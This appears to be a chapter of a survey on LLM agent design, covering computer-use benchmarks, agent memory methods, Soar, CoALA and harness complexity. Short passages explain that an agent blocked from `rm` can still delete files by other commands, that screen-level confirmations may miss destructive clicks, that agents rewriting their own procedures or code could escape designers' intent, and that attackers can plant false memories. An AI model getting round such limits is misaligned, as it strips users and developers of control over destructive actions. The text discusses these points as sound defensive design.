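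XLANG Lab has since made a much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and include claiming expenses with receipts scattered across several services. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks and, counting partial work, passed an average of 54.8% of the checks. The agents rarely failed at basic screen control. More often they forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

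Scores have risen since then. Steel.dev, a company that tracks reported results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for finished tasks and 77.9% with partial credit. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so the increase over Opus 4.8 does not measure progress exactly.

### Comparison with named tools

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the 676 macOS tasks in MacAgentBench when it ran in OpenClaw, a harness with a command line, scripting and ready-made procedures for common tasks. It solved 39.2% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard (Help Net Security, *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, 2026).

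Most of this gap came from the recipes. On tasks that matched a recipe, Claude in OpenClaw scored 89.4%, compared with 55.9% for an agent using only the screen. On tasks without one, OpenClaw had no advantage, and most models did worse in it than with the screen alone. A recipe is close to a named tool, since somebody has already worked out how to do the job. The results therefore support using a prepared method where one exists more than using the command line in general.

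| Action space | Reach | Cost | How mistakes show up | Forbidding one dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tools | Whatever developers have made into tools | Definitions and results fill the context | The harness catches calls that break the schema, but not wrong values | Easy: remove the tool or refuse the call |
| Code | Any function or software package the program can load | One query can cover many calls | Crashes produce error messages, but faulty logic may not | Easy if the code can act only through named tools, otherwise hard |
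| Shell | Any installed program and any file the account can open | Low for short commands, though outputs can be long | Many commands report errors, and tests can check the result | Hard: many commands have the same effect |
| Screen | Nearly anything a person could do at that computer | Frequent screenshots and many small steps | The agent has to notice them in a later screenshot | Hard: the harness sees coordinates and keystrokes |

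Screen control usually takes the most time and money of these. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, cites a 2025 study that found agents took longer than people on OSWorld tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of realistic delays, 47% less than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Simular Sai, another agent on Steel.dev's list, cost $15.70 per task.

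The NorthCUA team reduced the delay by training a version of its smallest model to select common actions from a list and write text only when an action needed it. On web tasks that both versions completed, this version was 2.3 times as fast.

With named tools, a developer can stop an assistant from deleting files by leaving out `delete_file` and making sure no other tool can erase or overwrite a file. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling lets the developer keep this control over their own tools, because scripts can call only the tools the developer has approved for them. Each call also still names its tool, so a harness can refuse one call while the rest of the script runs.

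Blocking the `rm` command does not stop an agent with shell access from deleting files. The agent can still delete them with `find . -delete` or a line of Python, or destroy their contents by overwriting them. An agent with no bad intent may do this if `rm` is blocked and another command seems to do the job.

When an agent acts on a screen, the harness may receive only `click(812, 430)`. It could look up that point in the accessibility tree and find a button labelled "Delete", but the label might just as well be "OK", and the agent could press the Delete key instead. According to The Decoder, Google offers an option for Gemini 3.5 Flash that requires the user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions. This protects the user only if the system recognises such an action in time. Removing the account's permission to delete files is more reliable, as is running the agent in a sandbox,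 an isolated environment where a deletion does little harm.

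## Memory across steps and sessions

A language model keeps nothing from one query to the next, which is why Sumers and colleagues call it stateless. An agent's memory is the information that the harness carries over. In a short task, the harness can resend the whole record each time, but in a long one this uses many tokens. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total probably counts much of the text repeatedly. A new session usually starts with an empty record, so anything the agent needs from earlier sessions must come from storage.

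### How performance falls as the context fills

Agents also get worse at using their context as it fills, even when there is room left. Researchers call this context rot. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured it in *LOCA-bench* with 15 tasks, such as collecting a student's final exams from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and added more courses, announcements and emails. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, by the number of tokens needed to read all the relevant data. Each figure comes from 75 runs.

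| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
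| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

When the record outgrew a model's context window, the harness cut off the oldest text. This explains part of the drop for models with smaller windows, but is unlikely to explain it for Gemini 3 Flash, whose window holds a million tokens. Some agents stopped looking too soon. One fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and ended the task. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

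Larger data sets also mean more work, so these results don't show that length alone is the cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this by padding the context with extra text. Padding lowered success overall but didn't make it fall faster as the number of steps grew, so the study attributes that decline to the steps themselves. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) could find a fact in a long text. Adding one statement with a conflicting value for that fact multiplied the loss by 9 to 110, while length explained only 2–8% of the variation. If this also holds for large models, removing outdated or conflicting text should help more than just shortening the context.

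### Four kinds of memory

Researchers usually divide an agent's memory into four kinds, with names taken from cognitive science. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about buildings, describes these terms as engineering analogies.

Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current task. For the calendar assistant, this includes the user's request, the search results and the identifier `evt_482`.

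Episodic memory records past events. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character has a dated list of what it has observed, such as two people planning a Valentine's Day party.

Semantic memory holds general facts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes down lessons after a failure, for example that the kitchen has no dishwasher.

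Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, including the model's parameters, the harness code and any procedures the agent saves. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that saves programs, such as one for making a stone shovel. Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory the riskiest kind to let an agent write, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent get around what its designers intended.

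The boundaries are loose. Shinn and colleagues call their agent's lessons episodic, while Sumers and colleagues count them as semantic.

### Clearing, summarising and taking notes

The simplest way to free up space is to delete old tool results. Anthropic offers this as "context editing" and recommends it for long conversations in which the early results no longer matter. The risk is that the harness may delete a result the assistant still needs. If it deleted $o_2$ before step 3 of the calendar example, the assistant would lose `evt_482` and have to search again.

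The harness can instead ask the model to summarise the history, then replace the history with the summary. This is called compaction. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* explains why its timing matters. A harness that summarises at regular intervals may interrupt a subtask and erase something the model still needs. One that waits until the context window is nearly full leaves old errors there for many steps.

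A third method is to give the agent a tool for creating, reading, editing and deleting files. The agent can then save an identifier or a plan before the harness removes it from the context.

Zeng and colleagues compared these methods on tasks with 128,000 tokens of data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for each method and for calling tools from a script, as described in the previous section.

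| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Summarising the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Memory files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling tools from a script | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Clearing and summarising changed each result by at most two runs out of 75. This was a weak test of both methods for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the harness applied them only above 200,000 tokens, and these models' runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens without them. With memory files, Gemini completed seven more runs and GPT-5.2 four more, but DeepSeek completed two fewer. Scripts gave the best or joint best result for every model, probably because they keep long tool results out of the context.

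Shortening the context can also hurt performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% when agents kept their full history, and by about 50% when the harness compressed it.

### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the context

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) combines summaries, notes and retrieval. Its design is based on operating systems, which move data between a computer's limited main memory and its disk. The model's context contains fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages and tool results. A database outside the context keeps every message.

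GPT-4 then had a window of 8,192 tokens. With the example thresholds that Packer and colleagues give, text moves as follows:

1. When the context is 70% full, at about 5,700 tokens, the harness adds a warning to the queue. The model can then call functions that copy important facts into its notes or into a separate archive.
2. When the context is full, the harness removes about half a window's worth of messages from the queue. It produces a new summary from these messages and the previous summary, and puts it at the front of the queue.
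3. If the model later needs a removed message, it calls a search function. The harness adds the results to the end of the queue, one page at a time so that they don't overflow the context.

In one test, the model had to answer questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 got 32.1% right when it had only a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full text. This is strong evidence that summaries lose details, but weaker evidence that search is necessary, because the five sessions had only about 60 short messages, which would have fitted in GPT-4's context window.

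Search also depends on the model knowing there is something to look for. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory blindness" when an agent doesn't know that its archive contains an important fact.

### Ranking memories

A harness can also retrieve memories automatically. *Generative Agents* gives each memory the score

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

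Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every in-game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives when the agent stores the memory. Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation, using the same kind of vectors as tool search. The harness rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three scores and puts the memories with the highest totals into the context.

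Suppose the calendar assistant has three memories, last retrieved 240, 2 and 24 hours ago, and the user asks it to find a time for another meeting with Priya. In this invented example, each cell shows the original value and then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya doesn't take meetings on Friday afternoons | 0.30 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
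| The user moved the budget review to Friday at 14:00 | 0.99 → 1 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 1.87 |
| The user has booked a dentist's appointment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.85 |

The most useful memory ranks first, but only narrowly, because its age lowers its score. The formula also doesn't check whether a memory is still true. If Priya has since changed her hours, the first memory will still rank highly. Retrieving it resets its recency to 1, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again.

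The characters also turn events into general conclusions. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the model reads the latest 100 records, writes questions about them, retrieves relevant memories and writes down its inferences, called reflections. When a character named Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, if he had reflections to draw on, and otherwise chose the neighbour he met most often, though they only saw each other in passing.

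### Voyager: saved programs as new actions

Saved procedures can make a large action space easier to search. In a ten-step task with 20 sensible actions per step, a saved procedure that carries out five of the steps adds one option at each step but reduces the number of choices from ten to six. That cuts the number of possible sequences from $20^{10}$ (about ten trillion) to $21^6$ (about 86 million).

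Voyager applies this idea in Minecraft, where players gather materials to make better and better tools. GPT-4 proposes a goal and writes a program to achieve it. The harness runs the program and returns any errors to GPT-4, which revises the program. Another GPT-4 query checks whether the goal has been met. If so, the harness saves the program in a library along with a vector that represents its description. If four rounds of revision don't succeed, the agent tries another goal. For each new goal, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs, and GPT-4 can call them in the next program it writes.

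Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with the library and three times without it. They then tested it on new goals in a new world, where it started with no materials. The table shows the average number of rounds of prompting needed.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tools | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tools | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tools | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tools | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
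| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference when Voyager was making its first tools and the library was still nearly empty. In the new world, it reduced the number of rounds by 22–47%. Three runs per goal is very few, but the library reduced the rounds for all four goals. It mostly saved time, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts in the new world without it. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with it and none without it.

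### Learning from failures and successes

Reflexion stores advice instead of programs. When an attempt fails, a language model reads the trajectory and the previous lessons and writes what the agent should do differently. The agent then retries the task with its latest lessons, usually no more than three, in the context.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on the 134 ALFWorld household games that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. An attempt counted as failed if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 games (97%), about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing lessons. Each retry was in the same household, so the agent could directly use a lesson about where an object wasn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lessons help with new tasks.

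*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this transfer. Its agent works through a series of different tasks without seeing the correct answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent writes several general lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For the next task, the harness retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

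On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and reduced the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Learning from failed attempts also helped. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

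As an agent accumulates lessons, they need to be organised. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can fall if a model rewrites all its notes after every task. In one run on AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved with no notes.

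ACE keeps its notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. One model query attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so no single query can erase the rest. ACE beat other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, it matched the best agent on the AppWorld leaderboard at the time, which used GPT-4.1.

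### Skill files

Many agents now use skills, which are folders of instructions that can also contain scripts, templates and examples. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces them to Voyager's library. The main file, `SKILL.md`, is in ordinary language, so both people and agents can write skills, and different models can use the same ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had written for that type of work. The skills, which did not contain the answers, raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by between 4 and 26 percentage points. However, *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that results on 13 of the tasks were worse with skills.

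In three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before starting. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and harness | No skills | Expert skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

The self-written skills did harm because the agents sometimes failed to find them, spent effort on writing them instead of on the task, or followed advice that was wrong but stated confidently. This is consistent with the results from ReasoningBank and Voyager, because their agents wrote memories after trying a task, while an agent that writes a skill beforehand has no new information to put in it.

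Other methods do build skills from experience. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) describes SkillWeaver, which turns patterns of web browsing into reusable functions, and ProcMEM, which stores each procedure with conditions for starting and stopping it.

### Stale, wrong and irrelevant memories

A memory that was correct when the agent stored it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, old notes made Qwen3-8B more likely to move files that had since been locked. MemGPT lets the model replace an outdated fact in its notes, but the old message stays in the database, where a later search can find it. The model may then read two conflicting values, which is what caused the largest losses in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*.

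Other memories are wrong from the start. The judge in ReasoningBank was right about only 72.7% of attempts on the shopping tasks, so the agent must have stored lessons from some failures as if they were successes. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, success rates stayed about the same. An attacker can also plant a false memory.

A retrieved memory can also be true but irrelevant. On WebArena tasks that involve several websites, an older method that reuses successful routines reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 3.4%. That is a drop from three of 29 tasks to one, which could easily be chance. *RIZZ* (2026) is designed to prevent this kind of interference. It keeps separate notes for different families of tasks and requires evidence from several families before it adds a rule to the shared notes.

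Deleting old memories would reduce all these problems, but it is hard to predict which ones the agent will need. Yu and Hu (2026), in *VitaBench*, tested decisions to keep a memory unchanged, compress it, merge it with others or delete it. The best choice over a short period differed from the best choice over the full period in 60% of cases in one set of tests and 57% in another.

### Benchmarks of long-term memory

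*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LongMemEval and LoCoMo as the two most widely used public benchmarks. Both consist of questions about long records of conversations, 500 in LongMemEval and 1,540 in LoCoMo. Some LongMemEval questions require combining several sessions, working out when something happened or using the latest version of a fact that has changed. Others have no answer in the record, and the agent should say so.

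LongMemEval's histories are about 115,000 tokens long, so many current models can read one in full without long-term memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that BEAM, a 2025 benchmark, has histories of up to 10 million tokens.

Reading the full history is not always best, even when it is possible. *RPMem* (2026) describes a method that stores memories in learned parameters instead of text. On PERMA, a test of memory across sessions, the method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than reading either the full history or none of it, across five models. In a further test with seven variants of the history, its accuracy averaged 86.5%.

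It is easier to test whether an agent can answer questions about the past than whether it acts on what it remembers. An assistant might correctly recall Priya's new working hours when asked, but still book a meeting outside them. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, which checks what the agent has changed by the end of a task. Its hardest tasks test whether the agent acts on the latest value of a fact. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), LongMemEval-V2 still uses questions, but they cover a web agent's own experience, including the workflows it has used and the ways it has repeatedly failed.

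## Cognitive architectures: Soar, CoALA and after

A cognitive architecture is a plan for a whole agent, covering its memories, the actions it can take and how it chooses among them. Researchers built such architectures for decades before language models were used as agents, and some of their ideas reappear in today's agents.

### Production systems

A production system is a set of rules, called productions, that each pair a condition with an action. As an example, Sumers and colleagues reproduce the rules for a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972.

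| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Between 70° and 72° | Stop |
| Below 32° | Call for repairs and turn on the electric heater |
| Below 70° and the furnace is off | Turn on the furnace |
| Above 72° and the furnace is on | Turn off the furnace |

At 65° with the furnace off, only the third rule applies. At 30° with the furnace off, the second and third both apply, so the system also needs control flow, a way to decide which rule to apply first.

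The earliest production systems used rules to rewrite strings of symbols. A few rules, tried in order of priority, can do arithmetic. For example, three rules can divide by five. The first turns `*|||||` into `|*`, the second halts if the string contains a `*`, and the third puts a `*` at the front. Given eleven strokes, only the third rule applies at first. The first rule then applies twice and leaves `||*|`, which means 2 remainder 1.

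### Soar

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. It puts a production system inside a complete agent. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories: procedural (the rules), semantic and episodic.

In Soar a rule is not itself an action. The agent chooses among operators, such as moving a block or looking up a fact, and separate rules propose, evaluate and apply them. Each decision cycle has five phases:

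1. New perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
2. All matching rules that propose or evaluate operators fire in parallel, until none are left.
3. A fixed procedure compares the resulting preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules apply it, by changing working memory or preparing a command.
5. The commands go out, for example to a robot's motors.

In Laird's example, an agent has to build a tower of blocks. One rule proposes a move to the table for each uncovered block that sits on another block. A second rejects any move that would take a block off the tower, and a third sends the motor command for the selected move.

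Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, propose several without a way to choose between them, or propose one that the agent doesn't know how to carry out. It then opens a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. Suppose a Soar version of the calendar assistant finds two free hours on Friday, at 14:00 and 16:30, and has no rule for preferring either. In the substate, it works out that the later hour would run past the end of the user's working day at 17:00, so it rejects that option.

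Soar then learns from the impasse through chunking. It traces which facts the result depended on and compiles them into a new rule, which here rejects any hour that runs past the working day. The next time, the rule fires at once and no impasse arises.

Soar can also learn the value of operators from rewards, but it uses these values only when other preferences leave the choice open. A robot can therefore learn how fast to approach an object while fixed rules prevent collisions from the start.

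Cognitive architectures were used in robots, military simulations and tutoring software, but AI researchers lost interest in them. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the architectures working only where logical statements could describe the situation, and to the many rules people had to write in advance. For a request such as "push my call with Priya back a bit", somebody would have to write rules to turn the words into logic, and more rules for the many other ways of asking. A language model handles such wording without those rules. Language models can also help with the older approach. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

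### A language model as a production system

Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model is itself a kind of production system. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ a continuation, the model carries out the production

$$X \to X\,Y$$

Many continuations are possible, and the model picks one with probability $P(Y \mid X)$. Ordinary software can add productions of its own. When a program looks up a passage $O$ before the model answers a question $Q$ with $A$, the sequence is

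$$Q \to Q\,O \to Q\,O\,A$$

The program takes the first step and the model takes the second. An agent's loop has the same form, with the model adding actions and the harness adding observations. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the control structures researchers built around productions may also suit language models.

This is a reason to try those structures, but not evidence that they help. Anyone can read the thermostat's rules and delete one, whereas a model's "rules" are spread over billions of parameters. A model also needs less outside control than a list of rules does, because $P(Y \mid X)$ already ranks the possible next steps.

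### CoALA's actions and decision cycle

CoALA, the framework Sumers and colleagues built on this analogy, describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision-making. It divides actions into one external kind, called grounding, and three internal kinds.

| Action | What it does | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Acts on the outside world and brings back an observation | Searching the calendar, moving the event, writing to the user |
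| Retrieval | Copies from long-term memory into working memory | Looking up Priya's usual hours |
| Reasoning | Uses working memory to add to working memory | Noting that 14:00 on Friday is free |
| Learning | Writes to long-term memory | Saving a change in Priya's hours |

Each decision cycle starts with planning. The agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluate them and select one. If it rejects them all, it proposes again. The agent then executes the selected action, which is either grounding (an external action) or learning, and the cycle restarts. It therefore chooses between learning and acting externally in each cycle, although most agents save memories on a fixed schedule.

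Sumers and colleagues use these terms to compare five agents from earlier sections. The memory column omits model parameters and fixed code, which every agent has.

| Agent | Long-term memory | External actions | Internal actions | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | None | Physical | None | Evaluates a fixed list |
| ReAct | None | Digital | Reasoning | Proposes |
| Voyager | Procedural | Digital | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes |
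| Generative Agents | Episodic, semantic | Digital, other agents | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes |
| Tree of Thoughts | None | Submitting an answer | Reasoning | Proposes, evaluates, selects |

In this comparison, Voyager and Generative Agents have long-term memory but don't weigh several actions against each other. Tree of Thoughts weighs many options but has no long-term memory, and its only external action is to submit an answer. Sumers and colleagues recommended combining careful planning with long-term memory in agents that act in realistic settings.

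### Designing a retail assistant

As a design exercise, Sumers and colleagues plan an assistant that helps customers find products. Its external actions are talking to the customer and showing search results. The designer first chooses which memories the agent has and what it may do with each.

| Memory | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current conversation | Read and write |
| Episodic | The customer's earlier purchases and conversations | Read and write |
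| Semantic | The items for sale | Read only |
| Procedural | The agent's code, including functions that query the other memories | Read only |

The assistant does not need to change the inventory or its own code, so the designer gives it no permission to do either. The designer then sets the decision procedure. The assistant should look at the customer's history before interpreting a request, and check whether the results fit before showing them. It can leave learning until the end, when it saves a summary of the conversation.

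Suppose a customer asks for the same running shoes as last time, but wider. The assistant retrieves the earlier purchase to find the model and size, then searches for a wide version. It gets three results, rejects two because they are different models, and shows the third. It then saves a note that the customer needs a wide fit. If the shoes were a gift, the note will be wrong, and nothing in the design prevents the assistant from relying on it next time.

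Sumers and colleagues suggest giving an agent the smallest action space sufficient for its task. More actions make each decision harder, and they note that agents with many actions, such as Voyager, rely on more customised decision procedures. Extra actions also add risk, so they propose working out the worst an agent could do with its actions and removing any it doesn't need. For example, a tool for cancelling orders would not help the retail assistant find shoes, but a mistaken call could cancel an order the customer wanted.

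"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (CoALA) warns most strongly about agents that rewrite their own code. Voyager only adds new skills, but an agent could in theory also change how it learns or makes decisions. A faulty decision procedure affects every later choice, including whether to undo the change, while a faulty skill does harm only when the agent uses it.

In 2023 they knew of no agent that did this. Developers have since come closer. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes ADAS and AFlow, which search through agent designs written as code and use test results to improve them. Both do this between tasks, not during them. Another system, SkVM, rewrites skills that keep failing and restores the old version if the new one does worse. This is a sensible safeguard as long as the agent can't rewrite it. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own harness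 for *NetHack*.

### Does CoALA predict anything?

CoALA is better at describing agents than at predicting which will succeed. An agent with a plain shell and one with SWE-agent's special commands would have the same entry in CoALA's table of agents, since both reason, act on a computer and propose one action at a time. But GPT-4 Turbo solved clearly more software tasks with the special commands than with the plain shell.

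Some critics object that the categories are too loose even as a description. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that CoALA separates semantic from episodic memory but has no separate rules for updating each. A fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while a record of one event should fade unless it becomes part of a pattern. In the calendar example, Priya's working hours are a fact that may need replacing, and last week's request to move a meeting is an event that soon stops mattering. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA also has no formal counterpart to chunking, so it does not specify how an agent should turn a solved problem into a lasting skill.

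Sumers and colleagues suggested that longer context windows could make long-term memory less important. They also asked whether stronger models would need fewer coded rules and fewer separately trained helper models. In text games, current models do need fewer, since they play without CALM's ranking network. Longer windows have only partly reduced the importance of long-term memory, because context rot still limits how much they help.

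Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures, including Soar, with eight general-purpose agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. They counted two mechanisms as equivalent only if they matched in how they work as well as in name. Saving a checkpoint, for instance, is not equivalent to Soar's impasse handling, because it doesn't identify the type of failure or open a substate to resolve it.

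Current agents have many parts of Soar's learning process, but in separate systems. PALADIN matches types of tool error to ways of recovering, Shepherd can branch and reverse a run, and Reflexion changes its behaviour after a failure. None of the systems reviewed had the full chain from a specific impasse, through a protected substate, to a new rule.

Fan and Lan initially listed six such missing combinations, then found that GraSP, a system for choosing and repairing skills, already had one. They present the other five as ideas to test and don't claim that adding them would improve performance. One person assigned the ratings, which Fan and Lan call provisional. A missing mechanism might be worth adding, or it might be missing because language models don't need it.

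### Where the agent ends

CoALA distinguishes internal from external actions, but software agents have no physical boundary to separate the two. Sumers and colleagues instead classify a resource by who controls it. Live Wikipedia is external because other people can change it at any time. An offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as internal memory. Similarly, running code in the agent's own virtual machine is reasoning, while running it on an outside computer is grounding.

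CoALA uses a second test, how closely two parts depend on each other, to decide whether they form one agent or two. A prompt that proposes actions and a prompt written to evaluate those proposals belong to one agent. It may make more sense to treat two parts as separate agents if each would be useful alone.

The control test is useful because an agent should recheck anything that others can change. The shared calendar is external by this test, and the assistant's private notes are internal. A folder of skills that both the user and the agent edit falls in between. CoALA's comparison of agents has no column for who else can write to a memory, although this matters for security. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), work on cognitive architectures rarely deals with security, and work on agent security rarely considers how the agent is organised.

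### Later frameworks

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), including CoALA co-author Thomas Griffiths, say in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that CoALA left open how to build an agent. They propose the "agent template", a graph whose nodes are language models or tools and whose arrows show which outputs feed which inputs. The template for Tree of Thoughts has two models, one to generate steps and one to evaluate them. The Modular Agentic Planner has six, for tasks such as breaking down the problem, predicting the next state and spotting errors. It did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

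Templates copied from known algorithms can yield predictions about how agents will compare. If one algorithm beats another on a type of problem, an agent built on the first should also beat one built on the second. Liu and colleagues describe a test with two algorithms for exploring an unfamiliar situation. Posterior sampling always acts on a guess about how the world might be. Information-directed sampling will also take an action that has no chance of succeeding, provided it reveals enough information. A robot looking for the right office would try one office after another under the first method, but might check the building directory under the second.

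In a game of guessing a secret number code, the agent built on information-directed sampling tested unknown digits first and came closer to optimal play, as theory suggested. One could not have derived this prediction from CoALA's categories, though the evidence for it is one preliminary experiment on a small game.

Other frameworks catalogue the parts of an agent. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) lists 12 patterns, such as a planner and a recorder that saves the agent's state. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists 28, arranged by what each part does and how the parts connect. The different totals suggest researchers have not yet agreed on the basic units of an agent.

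### Simple and elaborate harnesses

Hand-built modules made more sense when models could not plan on their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many designs for dividing a task into parts predate reasoning models, which can often do this unaided. The dispute now is whether a harness with separate planners and checkers still outperforms a simple loop with a few good tools.

Simple harnesses have done about as well as complex ones, or better, at repairing software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, the range narrowed to 73.2–77.6%. The minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, less than a point below OpenHands, a full agent framework. The comparison is rough because the harnesses did not all use the same version of Opus, but the survey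 concludes that complexity does not predict success. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of harnesses for small models, cites the earlier example of Agentless, a deliberately narrow program that outperformed more agent-like designs on software tasks.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) tested three open-source harnesses on investment banking tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Running times differed substantially between harnesses, but quality differed only modestly, and no harness was consistently best for both models.

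The best evidence for elaborate harnesses comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which compared a ReAct loop with two designs that plan separately. In one, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In the other, it acts as planner, actor and rater. Five models made up to three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

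On the harder questions, the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for stronger models. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. For Opus and Sonnet, both planning designs beat ReAct, made fewer tool calls and recovered from more errors.

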